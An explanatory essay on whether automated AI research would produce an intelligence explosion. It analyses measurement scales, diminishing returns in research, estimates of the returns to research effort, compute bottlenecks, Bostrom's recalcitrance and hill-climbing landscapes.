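IQ tests rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about measuring AI, points out that someone with an IQ of 150 is therefore not 50% more intelligent than average. The proportionality thesis is about percentages, so it needs a scale on which percentages are meaningful.

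Chess seems to provide one, because players have an established measure of skill, the Elo rating. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, discusses a graph in which the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for several decades. Over the same period, computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. The previous post in the series used this contrast against Good's argument, calling Elo the "natural measure" of chess skill.

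Thorstad makes the same case more broadly. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found exponential growth in computing power but only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years.

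Some of the blog's readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality. In his Forethought paper, Ord explains why this objection has some merit, although he doesn't mention Thorstad. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, which statisticians define so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Every 400 points multiply the strength by ten. The table applies this to five chess programs, each rated 200 points above the last, when they play against the weakest of the five and draws are ignored.

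| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Progress is steady in rating points, exponential in odds and rapidly diminishing in the chance of winning. All three columns describe the same programs.

Ord's point removes the contrast between exponential inputs and linear results in chess, but it does not show that strength rises in proportion to computing power. For strength to double whenever computing power doubles, each doubling would have to add about 120 Elo points. If it added 60, strength would rise by only 41%, so returns to computing power would be less than proportionate on this scale as well. Chess programs also do not design chess programs, so the effect of computing power on skill at chess is only indirect evidence of how intelligence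 affects skill at design.

Thorstad invited critics to supply a plausible measure on which performance had consistently grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had done so. In 2025, the evaluation group METR introduced a candidate, the "time horizon". An AI system's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially, or perhaps faster.

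But a system with twice the time horizon is probably not twice as capable. According to the forum post, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this single update would have advanced AI more than all earlier research combined. The post suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady progress in ability would look exponential when measured in minutes. On another measure, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark scores, progress has been closer to a straight line.

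Winning odds do not solve the problem outside games. According to the post, a model that beats another in 999 out of 1,000 programming contests may be only a little better but very consistent, so the result does not show that it is a thousand times better at programming.

### What survives a change of scale

Whether strict tracking holds can depend on the scale used to measure G. If it holds for G, it also holds for twice G or G squared, but it may not hold for the logarithm of G. For example, if successive systems score 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each score is ten times the last, but the logarithms of the scores are 2, 3 and 4, so the gains fall from 50% to 33%. Chalmers and Thorstad could therefore agree on everything a series of machines can do and still disagree about whether the returns are diminishing.

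The answers to some questions don't depend on which scale is used to measure intelligence, as long as the scales rank the systems in the same order. These questions include whether a system can build a better one at all, whether successive systems ever reach a particular ability, such as doing a research team's work for a year in a day, and how many generations that takes.

Whether capability has a ceiling can depend on how it is measured. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar in this sense, even though the logarithm grows only linearly when the quantity grows exponentially. But if an AI system makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between mistakes can grow without limit while the share of correct answers only approaches 100%.

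The most defensible form of the thesis is therefore one without percentages, in which each system can build a better one for enough generations that the improvements add up to some specified ability far beyond the human level. Diminishing returns would then be an obstacle if the series stopped short of that ability or took too long to reach it. This version would require a new definition of AI++, because Chalmers's definition uses a comparison between humans and mice that relies on distances in intelligence, and those distances depend on the scale used to measure it.

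Economists and AI researchers often avoid the difficulty by studying efficiency instead of intelligence. A new system that does the same work with half the computing power is twice as efficient, and nobody has to decide what "twice as intelligent" means. But as Ord points out, a model of growing efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Even with unlimited computing power, systems like today's might still do badly at tasks with no clear way to score the answers.

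## Why each improvement tends to cost more than the last

Improvements can take more and more work to find even if the people or machines looking for them don't get worse at it. The simplest example is a search that involves no skill.

### How often a random search finds something better

Suppose an engineer tests designs at random and keeps the best one so far. The first design is automatically a record. The second is as likely to be better than the first as worse, so it has a one in two chance of setting a record. The third has a one in three chance of being the best of the three. In general, the nth design beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/n, so the hundredth has a 1% chance.

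Adding up these chances (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on) gives the expected number of records. A thousand tests produce about 7.5 records and a million produce about 14.4, so the first thousand tests yield more records than the next 999,000. However many tests the engineer has done, doing that many again has an even chance of finding something better.

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum used this kind of search to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In his model, each idea is a random draw, and its inventor can patent it only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The expected number of patents for a product goes up by one each time the total number of ideas is multiplied by about 2.7, so research has to grow exponentially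 to keep patents coming at a steady rate.

### How much better each find is

The 1/n rule holds for any independent draws, whether excellent designs are common or rare. The size of the gains depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly designs become rarer as they get better. The tallest of a million men is only slightly taller than the tallest of a thousand, because height has a thin tail. Wealth has a heavy tail, so the richest of a million people may be a hundred times as rich as the richest of a thousand.

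*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) derives how the quality of the best design found grows with the number of designs tested. It grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number if quality follows a normal distribution, with the logarithm if the distribution is exponential, and as a power of the number if it is Pareto, which has a heavy tail. The table compares the three cases, with quality scaled so that the best of the first thousand designs has a quality of 1. In the Pareto example, a design that is twice as good is eight times as rare.

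| Distribution of quality | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million | Best of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (measured from the average) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Pareto | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The expected number of records is the same in every row. With the exponential distribution, each record adds the same amount on average, so the percentage gains shrink. With the Pareto distribution, the percentage gain stays the same, at about 40% for a typical record in this example. Seven such gains make a design about ten times as good.

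Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), which presents an earlier version of his model, proved that only a Pareto distribution gives constant percentage gains. He therefore assumed one to explain why a steady flow of patents had accompanied steady productivity growth. This inference from economic history is reasonable but indirect, since nobody can sample undiscovered ideas and measure their quality.

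A heavy tail keeps the percentage gains from shrinking, but each improvement still takes more tests to find than the last. A fixed number of researchers will therefore make slower and slower progress in percentage terms with any of the three distributions.

Jones was uncomfortable assuming a Pareto distribution, and suggested that the number of possible ideas might grow fast enough to make up for a thin tail. If ideas are recipes that combine existing ingredients, 10 ingredients make about a thousand recipes, 20 make about a million, and each further ingredient doubles the number. If the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, each new ingredient improves the best recipe by the same amount, so exponential growth in ingredients produces exponential growth in quality.

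The model makes the strong assumption that researchers can learn how good every recipe is. Jones repeats a remark that the economist George Akerlof is said to have made at a seminar, that most combinations are probably like "chicken ice cream". But a hundred ingredients make about 10<sup>30</sup> recipes, so researchers could get through them only by dismissing almost all of them without a test.

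Both economists keep the distribution fixed. Kortum did so for simplicity, but noted that a successful idea might create general knowledge that improves later ideas. A leap to a new kind of design could have this effect. The first ten tests of a new approach should yield about three records, as the first ten tests of the old one did, although the early records may still be worse than the best old design.

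### Computer chips and other fields

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) examined whether progress in real research takes more effort over time. They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If the same percentage growth requires twice as many researchers, research productivity has halved.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up this pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell to less than an eighteenth of its original level. Thorstad gives the period as 1971 to 2014, which covers about 21 doublings, so each doubling took on average about 14% more researchers than the one before.

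Agriculture shows a similar pattern. According to figures Thorstad cites, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, after inflation, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Growth per dollar therefore fell by almost half. He also mentions drug development, where a billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Part of that much larger fall may come from stricter safety rules and more expensive trials, rather than from good ideas becoming harder to find.

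AI research has also used up some of its easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers can make each of these discoveries only once.

### The growth equation for AI research

Economists have a standard equation for research that gets harder, which Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research labour. Then

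growth rate of A = c × L<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>,

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, it adds only 41%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once technology is twice as good. If β is 0, ideas don't get any harder to find.

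With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, progress slows down. AI changes this because better technology can also supply more researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A be the efficiency of their software, or how much research they get out of a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available, the amount of research labour is C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

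growth rate of A = c × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>.

If computing power is fixed, only the last term changes. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, but it also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, a doubling of research produces more than one doubling of efficiency, which, as Tadepalli puts it, more than pays for the next doubling of research. (Ord's Forethought paper uses the letter r for a different number, 1 + λ − β, but the threshold is again 1.)

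Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If r is 0.7, each doubling requires about 2.7 times as much research as the last. The workforce has only doubled, so the second doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the first, or about 16 months. If r is 1.5, each doubling requires only 1.59 times as much research, so the doubled workforce finishes the second in about 0.79 times as long, or about 9.5 months.

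| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 39 months | 174 months | 53.5 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 4.8 months | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 0.7, progress becomes very slow but never stops, because the equation has no ceiling. At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into about 58 months. This can't happen in practice, partly because the equation leaves out generation time.

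The two cases differ greatly, and Tadepalli's estimate for AI research is close to 1 with a wide margin of error, so it is hard to predict whether progress would speed up or slow down.

In the equation, researchers are also interchangeable, so enough copies of a weak AI system could do the work of a strong one, just as enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates efficiency from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI systems can do. In his model, both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold up the rest, while improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks.

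### Bostrom's recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simpler formula, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit of intelligence.

If a more intelligent system contributes proportionately more effort and recalcitrance (the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom got an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. A system twice as intelligent then supplies twice the effort and needs only half as much for each further unit, so its intelligence grows four times as fast. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months,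 passes a thousand times its initial level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Bostrom assumed that β is 0 in the growth equation. To support this, he supposed, based on Moore's law and progress in software, that a system's capacity doubled every 18 months with "roughly constant" effort. For that to happen, recalcitrance would have to be falling in this way.

Thorstad objects that effort was not constant. The chip industry kept Moore's law going only by increasing its research effort about eighteenfold. He adds that intelligence did not double every time the hardware did. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising too steeply for Bostrom's model to produce even exponential growth.

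The first point refutes Bostrom's assumption about effort, but on its own it does little to weaken his conclusion. Moore's law multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million between 1971 and 2014. If effort grew eighteenfold, the effort needed for each additional transistor still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit, so on this measure it fell steeply, though less steeply than he assumed. The number of transistors doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which corresponds to an r of about 5. That is far above the threshold of 1, even though research productivity fell eighteenfold.

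The argument therefore depends mostly on Thorstad's second point. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, the industry needed 18 times the effort for the same increase, so recalcitrance rose. But this again depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Also, r could be high for chips but not for AI software, and chips can't do research without software.

Bostrom gave other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, at least for a time. After building the first brain emulation, programmers might quickly make it faster by leaving out unnecessary detail. An AI that had learned from a small database might improve by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds both suggestions plausible but doubts that either would lead to much improvement. Bostrom conceded that emulation might soon reach diminishing returns, and the Library of Congress contains information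 that humanity already has.

### Whether AI researchers can escape the problem

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish live in shallow water and bite easily. The rest are deeper and more cautious, so the time between catches grows from minutes to hours, days or weeks. He accepts that AI researchers would have some advantages. Human research slows partly because nobody can keep up with everything already known, and AI systems are much better at this. But he argues that running out of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents", so replacing the researchers won't prevent it.

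In a random search, a machine that runs a million tests in the time an engineer runs a thousand can expect to find only about seven more records, meaning results better than all earlier ones. The machine then has an even chance of finding nothing better in its next million tests, just as the engineer does in the next thousand.

However, how hard a discovery is depends partly on who is looking for it. Suppose an AI system can recognise the worst 99% of random designs without testing them. Its first thousand tests then achieve as much as 100,000 random ones, adding between four and five record-breaking designs on average. This gain happens only once, and records soon become rarer again. A series of better researchers can postpone this slowdown repeatedly, but only if they improve fast enough to keep up with the problem's growing difficulty.

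Thorstad's claim is therefore a good reason to think β is above zero. As he points out, many people who argue for an explosion already build this into their models. To show that progress would slow down, he needs the stronger claim that β is greater than λ, which the fishing analogy doesn't support. He correctly warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement, but the workforce grows over the same cycles. At r = 1.5, the research needed for a doubling grows about a hundredfold over ten doublings, while AI labour grows about a thousandfold.

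## Measured returns to AI research

If the growth equation is roughly right, the course of AI progress after full automation depends on r, the returns to research effort. Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate their ratio, r, from the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. Suppose efficiency doubled every eight months while research effort doubled every twelve. Efficiency then doubled 1.5 times for each doubling of effort, so r is 1.5. The growth in effort measures how much extra research was needed to keep progress steady as ideas became harder to find.

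The method needs only these two rates, but estimates of both vary widely.

### Counting the research and its results

Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which makes r 1.07. But r would be very different if effort were measured another way. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would make r 4.4. If computing power for experiments counts as an input alongside staff, inputs have grown about 3.2-fold a year, and r would be 0.8.

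It is hard to say which count of researchers is right. Leading companies use ideas from universities and from one another, so their progress does not depend only on their own staff. Some studies instead count everyone who publishes papers in a field. Chan and colleagues point out that defining the field narrowly leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also drives progress, while defining it broadly counts too many people. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique for training deep networks that came from computer vision. Missing a fixed share of the researchers does not affect the estimate of r, because only the growth rate matters. But academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would raise r.

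Efficiency is no easier to measure. Tadepalli combines four estimates of it, and the table shows the r that each would give alone with his figure for staff growth.

| What researchers measured | Efficiency growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
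| Computing power to reach a fixed performance in image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that help equally at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

He gives half the weight to the cost of running models, because it determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. But that estimate comes from the prices of a small set of models between April 2024 and November 2025, while the staff figures start in 2022.

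The very low figure in the last row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more in larger training runs produced a 2,700-fold gain, leaving about 2.6-fold for everything else. Much of what looks like software progress therefore depended on companies buying more hardware. Chan and colleagues warn that r would be lower than the historical data suggest if computing power stopped growing, which is the situation the growth equation describes.

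Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the available computing power. After that, further discoveries would achieve nothing until companies bought more chips. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because their employers kept scaling up. If computing power were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that use it better. This is plausible, but nobody can work out from past data how quickly they would find them.

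### The published estimates

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even with fixed hardware. Their estimates of r range from 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden used a central value of 1.2 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Also in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI by comparing progress with the volume of published research. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier studied computer chess.

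| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

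For reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, Ho and Whitfill's range is even wider, from 0.38 to 2.71. Their central values for the three subfields are between 1.2 and 1.9.

Most of the central values for r are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. Chess is the exception, with a central value below 1, and it has some of the best data because chess programs have had ratings for decades. A chess program is much narrower than a language model, so this doesn't show that r is below 1 for AI research in general, but it is a reason to be cautious about the higher figures.

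Ho and Whitfill have serious doubts about their own estimates. They had only an average rate of progress for each subfield, so they had to assume steady progress. They also question whether the growth equation applies at all. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but full automation could multiply research effort by a thousand or more within a few years. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at present running costs, OpenAI's computing power could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

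The separate exponents are even less reliable than the ratio. Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated work should keep the speedup below a factor of two. Errors in the two exponents may partly cancel in the ratio r, but the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between them.

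Chan and colleagues use these exponents to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does now, and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress would then become ten times as fast after about 17 months. With the same r, this would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 44 months if λ were 0.5. All three accelerations are fast, but they depend on r staying at about 1.4.

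### Capability and efficiency

Almost all of these estimates concern efficiency. In Tadepalli's model, as the previous section explained, capability (the share of research tasks that AI systems can do) also has to improve fast enough, so he estimates a separate return for each.

He can't measure capability directly, because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI systems can do. Instead, he uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon but none that are longer. He estimates how working time is divided between short and long tasks from 96 tasks that METR timed skilled people doing. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Because computing power is fixed in the model, he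 counts only the 46% of the growth in time horizons that he attributes to better software.

The tasks that need people put a ceiling on research output, however many AI systems work on the rest. Tadepalli defines the return to capability as the number of times this ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles. He estimates it at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), so doubling cumulative research raises the ceiling about elevenfold. He estimates the return to efficiency at only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). If these figures are right, AI systems would have plenty of research tasks to do, and the main difficulty would be getting enough work out of a fixed number of chips.

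The estimate for capability is uncertain. Tadepalli fits his curve to only 15 of the 96 tasks, those that took people more than four hours. If he had included all tasks longer than one hour, the return would be about 1.4. None of the tasks took more than 18.5 hours, while real research projects can take months. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and clear goals, which much research lacks, so time horizons may exaggerate how much research AI systems can do.

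To allow for such uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the six inputs to his calculation. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, as an explosion requires. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, but other reasonable ranges would give a different percentage, so he stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

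Of the model's six inputs, the rate of efficiency progress matters most to whether an explosion occurs. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, while learning the other five together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

This result is more useful than the 49% because it identifies what researchers should measure. But it holds only within the model, which leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments. Tadepalli calls compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

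### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it. If they can make up for a shortage of computing power by designing experiments more carefully, a large increase in AI labour could speed up research even without more chips. But if every promising idea needs a large test, most of the extra researchers would be waiting for computing power.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute computing power for labour. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period in which computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which a company increases computing power per employee when the price of computing power falls by 1% relative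 to wages. An elasticity above 1 means that labour and computing power can largely replace each other, while an elasticity below 1 means that a shortage of either holds back research.

They analysed the data in two ways and got opposite results. When they treated all research computing power alike, the elasticity was 2.58, so a shortage of chips would not be a serious obstacle. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

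The requirements for an explosion with fixed computing power differ accordingly:

| Elasticity | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's share of research spending above 1 |
| Below 1 | Accelerating progress even with a constant number of human researchers |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last requirement fairly implausible, since it would mean that ideas were getting easier to find. Even the middle case would require r to be above 3, because computing power makes up about two thirds of research spending and labour only a third. Multiplied by labour's share, Ho and Whitfill's central values of 1.2 to 1.9 would shrink to between 0.4 and 0.6.

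Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also lacked data on how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, which makes it very hard to learn what effect a change would have. They acknowledge that the estimate based on these experiments could be "badly wrong". The other estimate, based on raw computing power, fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of computing power. And if raw computing power were the right measure, taking the size of the largest models into account should not have changed the answer so much.

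Other evidence partly supports the pessimistic version. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that most increase capabilities at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Eth and Davidson argue in response to this kind of worry that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. That helps if an experiment only has to reach a given level of performance, but not if experiments have to keep up with the largest models, because better algorithms also increase the effective size of those models.

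Software progress could accelerate greatly even if computing power limits it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83, low enough for computing power to be a bottleneck. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. The feedback loop would eventually fail, but by then a year might bring as much progress as decades at the earlier rate.

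### The other frictions

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence on all four of their frictions. They conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, although they say the data are limited and the models simplified. They find the evidence on computing power mixed. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and they may get better at it.

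Data could limit progress more in some fields than in others. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can generate their own training data where they can check the results quickly, as in mathematics and programming, but biology may depend on slow and expensive experiments. AI research is closer to programming, since an AI agent can make a change and measure its effect.

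There is less evidence on the remaining frictions. In economic models, sufficiently fast automation could overcome the bottleneck created by tasks that are hard to automate, but nobody knows which tasks those will be. There is also no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the process.

Chan and colleagues' conclusion about diminishing returns seems slightly too confident, because it relies mainly on Ho and Whitfill's central values. In two of the three subfields, the range for r includes values below 1, and Tadepalli's later estimate is barely above 1. Chan and colleagues do give reasons why r could be higher than the estimates. For example, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after initial training. They also accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

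The frictions can also add up. An r of 1.5 is enough for acceleration if nothing else slows progress, but not if a shortage of experiments halves the benefit of extra researchers. So even if no single friction is likely to stop an explosion, all four together might.

### Rising spending at AI companies

Some critics think that AI companies' spending already shows that AI is not improving itself. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that each improvement should take less effort if AI is improving itself, but companies are spending more. By his figures, annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Meanwhile, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

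The test scores are weak evidence of diminishing returns, because no model can score more than 100%. Gains had to shrink as models approached that maximum, regardless of how their underlying abilities changed.

Rising spending is better evidence, but it supports only the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. With an r of 1.5, a company that wants efficiency to double every year has to increase its research effort tenfold over five years. As El Louadi describes, its costs rise steeply and progress doesn't accelerate. But efficiency grows 32-fold over the same five years, so if AI systems did the research, the supply of labour would grow faster than the work requires.

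El Louadi's figures suggest that efficiency has grown faster than research effort, but he would need the reverse to show that r is below 1. Spending doubled about 2.3 times in five years. If efficiency tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, it doubled almost eight times in that period, which would make r about 3.5.

This estimate is surely too high, because spending is a poor measure of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that growth in spending combines growth in the amount of research with changes in its price. Computing power gets cheaper quickly and wages do not, so research effort may have grown much faster than spending. Companies may also spend more because they expect research to pay off, in which case rising spending is partly a sign of high returns.

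El Louadi is right that people and new hardware supplied most of the extra effort in the past. A high r doesn't produce an explosion until AI systems can supply that effort instead.

### How close AI research is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far AI systems are from doing this. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI bases on benchmarks. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They take r to be about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With these values, progress can accelerate without more people or chips only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

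Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure is likely to be lower still. They also expect it to rise, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

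The gap between 9% and 15% depends heavily on r. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models, the requirement would be about 8%, and AI research would already have passed it. With an r of 0.8, it would be about 19%. Since both values are plausible, the calculation is better for tracking change over time than for deciding whether AI research has met the requirement.

The inputs are changing too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out, partly because companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI labour. If agents did a large part of the research, effort would have grown faster than they assumed, and r would be lower unless efficiency had also grown faster.

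### Small steps and large jumps in one average

All these estimates treat progress as if it came from a single kind of research with a constant return, but some things can be improved much further than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity. AI systems might improve it very quickly, but they can at most double its efficiency. A rapid series of such gains could look like the start of an explosion and then end.

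The historical figures also mix small improvements to existing methods with occasional jumps to new ones. Suppose research effort doubled eight times over some period while efficiency doubled ten times, so that r was 1.25. If six of the ten doublings came from small improvements, which took up nearly all of the effort, r for that kind of work alone was about 0.75. Progress would then slow down if AI systems could make small improvements but no jumps, even though the historical average was above 1. AI systems that could find new methods more easily than people have might do better than the average.

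## Hill-climbing: how step-by-step improvement slows and stops

If AI systems can make small improvements but no jumps, self-improvement can go only as far as small improvements take it. In the simplest kind of hill-climbing, the designer changes one thing at a time and stops when no single change helps. Chalmers counts the ordinary extension of a method as hill-climbing, so the limits of this procedure also apply to his extendible methods.

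How soon a climb slows and how good the final design is both depend on the shape of the landscape. Much of the theory comes from biology, because a population of organisms climbs in a similar way when one helpful mutation after another spreads through it.

### The NK model

Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, described a family of artificial landscapes that range from a single smooth hill to a mass of separate peaks. Each design has N parts, and in the simplest version each part has two possible forms, 0 and 1. A part's contribution depends on its own form and on the forms of K other parts. It is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each combination of these K + 1 forms. The height of a design, which biologists call its fitness, is the average of its N contributions. Two designs are neighbours if they differ in exactly one part.

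Their smallest example has three parts that all affect one another (N = 3 and K = 2), which makes eight designs:

| Design | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The best design is 100, but suppose a climb starts at 011. Only one of its three neighbours, 111, is better, and any single change to 111 makes the design worse. The climb therefore ends there, at a height of 0.70. The best design is two changes away, but both routes to it pass through a design worse than 111, either 110 or 101.

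When K is 0, the parts don't interact. Each part has one form that is better regardless of the other parts, so the landscape has a single peak, and a climb can reach it from anywhere by correcting one part at a time. A random starting design has about half its parts in the worse form, so the climb takes about N/2 steps.

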